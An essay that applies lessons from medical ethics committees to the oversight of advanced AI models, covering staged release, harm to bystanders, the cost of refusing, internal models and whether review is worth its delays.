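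The power to suspend a model depends on how the company distributes it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone at once, which is faster than stopping a trial at ten hospitals. If people can download the model, nobody can recall the copies, so the lesson about suspension barely applies and the checks before release matter much more.

Drug researchers usually test a new medicine on a few dozen people before they give it to thousands. AI developers can copy this by releasing a model to a small group first, which gives the overseer something like the site and participant list of a drug trial. This works for harms that grow with the number of users, but less well if the model can help design a dangerous virus, since one user may be enough to cause the harm.

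### Harm to people who never used the model

American review boards must ignore long-range effects. An AI overseer bound by the same rule would miss the harm to the women whose photographs other people turned into sexualised images with Grok. Many of these women had presumably never used Grok themselves.

Researchers also find these wider harms difficult to foresee. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the risks of their work. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Applicants who thought more about larger effects had brought in specialists from other fields. At Stanford, 14 of the first 35 statements raised matters that an ordinary ethics committee would handle, such as participants'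 consent. The lesson about outside expertise therefore applies more strongly to AI, because a medical committee can often manage with doctors, but an AI body also needs people who understand fraud, policing or biological weapons.

Biosafety committees are a partial precedent for overseeing advanced AI, because they ask whether an organism could escape and infect people nearby. But their methods depend on containment, so they suit a model that a developer is testing on isolated computers, not one that the developer is about to sell to the public.

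Bystanders also cannot consent. Patients could refuse to join the Nairobi trial of AI Consult, and anyone who joins a study can normally leave it. Someone whose voice a fraudster clones with AI has no chance to refuse or withdraw. Committees spend much of their time on consent, but lessons about clearer consent forms don't apply to these people.

An overseer has to be stricter about risk when the people exposed to it haven't consented. An adult with cancer may reasonably accept a one in 1,000 chance of serious injury for a possible cure. A company can't justify imposing that risk on strangers on the same grounds, because they may gain nothing from its product.

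Medical researchers in the United States may test certain emergency treatments on unconscious patients, who cannot consent, but they must first consult the community and tell the public about the study. Sahoo and colleagues would go further with AI and give a binding vote on a system's use to the people it might target or watch.

Representation matters more in AI than in medicine, but it is harder to arrange. A hospital can find a committee member who knows the local district, but a handful of people can't speak for everyone a global model might affect. Stanford's panel had no community members in its first year. It would be more practical to give seats to the groups most exposed to a particular use, such as tenants if landlords plan to screen them with AI.

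### The cost of refusing

When Guinea-Bissau refused a trial, it lost the vaccine doses that the trial would have brought, but the refusal had little effect on its economy or defences. A refusal can matter much more to patients, as the zidovudine dispute showed. A government that refuses advanced AI may fear that its companies and army will fall behind its rivals'.

A government's fear that refusal would seriously harm the country may be exaggerated, but an overseer would still feel the pressure, as many ethics committees did during the COVID-19 pandemic. Protecting members from ministers therefore matters more for advanced AI. Without that protection, a power to refuse is less useful, because members will hesitate to use it when the government has this fear.

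Committees improve studies mostly by asking for changes, and that approach suits AI well. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators could eventually decide whether companies may release high-risk models. If tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, better safeguards or further training. A government would find it easier to support a month's delay to fix a model than a ban on it.

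How much a country loses by refusing also depends on what it refuses. A health ministry loses little by turning down one company's chatbot if three others sell something similar. It loses a lot only when no safer product can do the same job, or when its objection applies to all advanced models.

Countries would lose less by refusing if they agreed to refuse the same things. Sahoo and colleagues cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, up from five when it took effect, but far fewer than the 20 to 30 that some forecasters had expected by the 1980s. But powerful states can protect themselves and their allies from penalties, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003. Ethics committees offer little guidance on such agreements, because countries seldom need one to turn down a drug trial.

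### Models that outsiders have not seen

An ethics committee usually hears about a study because the researchers need its approval to get money or publish. A frontier developer can train a model and use it internally without asking anyone. Developers test and use their strongest models before releasing them, and may never release some.

Rules about approving releases are irrelevant to such models, as the Medicare breach showed. The lesson from Pfizer's trial in Kano is stronger for AI, because an overseer that waits for applications can miss the most dangerous work. The overseer's members may also judge the risks of AI by the models they have used, without knowing how much better the newest ones are.

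AI conferences have tried to use publication as a check, as medical journals do. In 2020, NeurIPS asked authors to discuss the effects of their research on society. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, then rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that earlier studies of such reviews did not examine whether the reviews shape research. The check also comes after the researchers have finished, and it misses models that companies keep secret, because there is no paper to review.

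Jordan's register would help if it included projects that companies don't intend to publish. She notes that drug companies already list their trials publicly while protecting trade secrets. The EU's AI Act has a narrower requirement that a company notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk. Like the Act's rules on access, this requirement may not cover a model that never goes on the market.

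Training on that scale needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it is harder to hide than a clinic treating 200 children. But regulators cannot tell from the amount of computing what a model can do. The 2025 proposal for regulating releases suggests testing models during and after training, so that regulators could learn about a dangerous ability before the company starts using it.

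### Does ethics review do more harm than good?

Some critics think medical ethics review is a mistake. BioEdge quotes Whitney and Schneider's argument that regulation "slows, discourages and stops life-saving research", so people die who would have lived if the results had come sooner. They find it disturbing that nobody weighs the rules' drawbacks against their benefits. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* criticises similar plans to require approval before AI products go on sale.

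The critics' best-known example is ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments in the 1980s. City Journal cites estimates that the cumbersome American consent process for the trial caused between 3,600 and 10,000 deaths by delaying it. If a treatment saves five in every 100 patients, and 10,000 patients a month would receive it once a trial had shown that it worked, then a six-month delay leads to 3,000 deaths.

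The result depends heavily on the length of the delay. *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, treats that length as crucial to the argument and adds that other critics have used Whitney and Schneider's fairly balanced work to make far more sweeping claims. ISIS-2 is also a favourable example because its treatments worked. Many experimental treatments are useless or harmful, and delaying their trials may spare people from them. An estimate based only on successful trials will therefore exaggerate the harm caused by review.

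Overseers have reasons to be too cautious. Undark (2024) reports Whitney's view that American review was more efficient before 1998, when a congressional inquiry led to tougher penalties. The government could suspend an institution's federally funded research, which meant patients could not join studies and scientists lost months or years of work. A board may face a scandal for approving a harmful study but rarely for delaying a good one by six months. An AI regulator would have the same incentive unless somebody also held it responsible for needless delay.

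Defenders of ethics review also have little evidence that it works. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, examined 198 studies and found no agreed criteria for judging ethics review. Coleman and Bouësseau warned that countries might be wasting scarce money on a process that protects nobody. Most respondents to a survey in Singapore, *Perspectives of Singaporean biomedical researchers and research support staff*, thought review did good overall, but a sizeable share saw no effect. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* calls on the US Congress to have the health department develop measures of how well boards assess trials and protect patients.

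The best reply to the critics is what researchers did when nobody could stop them. In Tuskegee they left men untreated for decades, and in Kano no committee asked when doctors would give a worsening child a proven drug. Much of the delay also comes from duplication, as in the COPCOV trial, and countries could reduce that without giving up review.

Whether reviewing AI models is worth the delay probably depends on how good the review is and which models it covers. Suppose a review delays each model by a month, which costs users $50 million, and one model in 100 would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage. A review that catches half the dangerous models prevents an average of $50 million of damage per model, which equals the cost of the delay. One that catches a tenth of them prevents only $10 million and costs five times what it saves. If only one model in 10,000 is dangerous, even the better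 review prevents an average of just $500,000 of damage per model.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that the critics would be right about a weak review or a thorough review of every minor model, and wrong about a competent review of the few models that could do enormous damage. Jordan's risk groups are therefore useful, even if sorting models into them is difficult.

Neither side can replace the invented figures with real ones, because the critics have not shown how much harm researchers would do without review and the defenders have not shown how much of that harm committees prevent. A new AI regulator could collect this evidence from its first case by recording how many days each review added and which serious faults the reviewers found that the developer had missed. It could also let some randomly chosen low-risk models skip review, then compare what happened after their release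 with what happened after the release of the low-risk models it reviewed.
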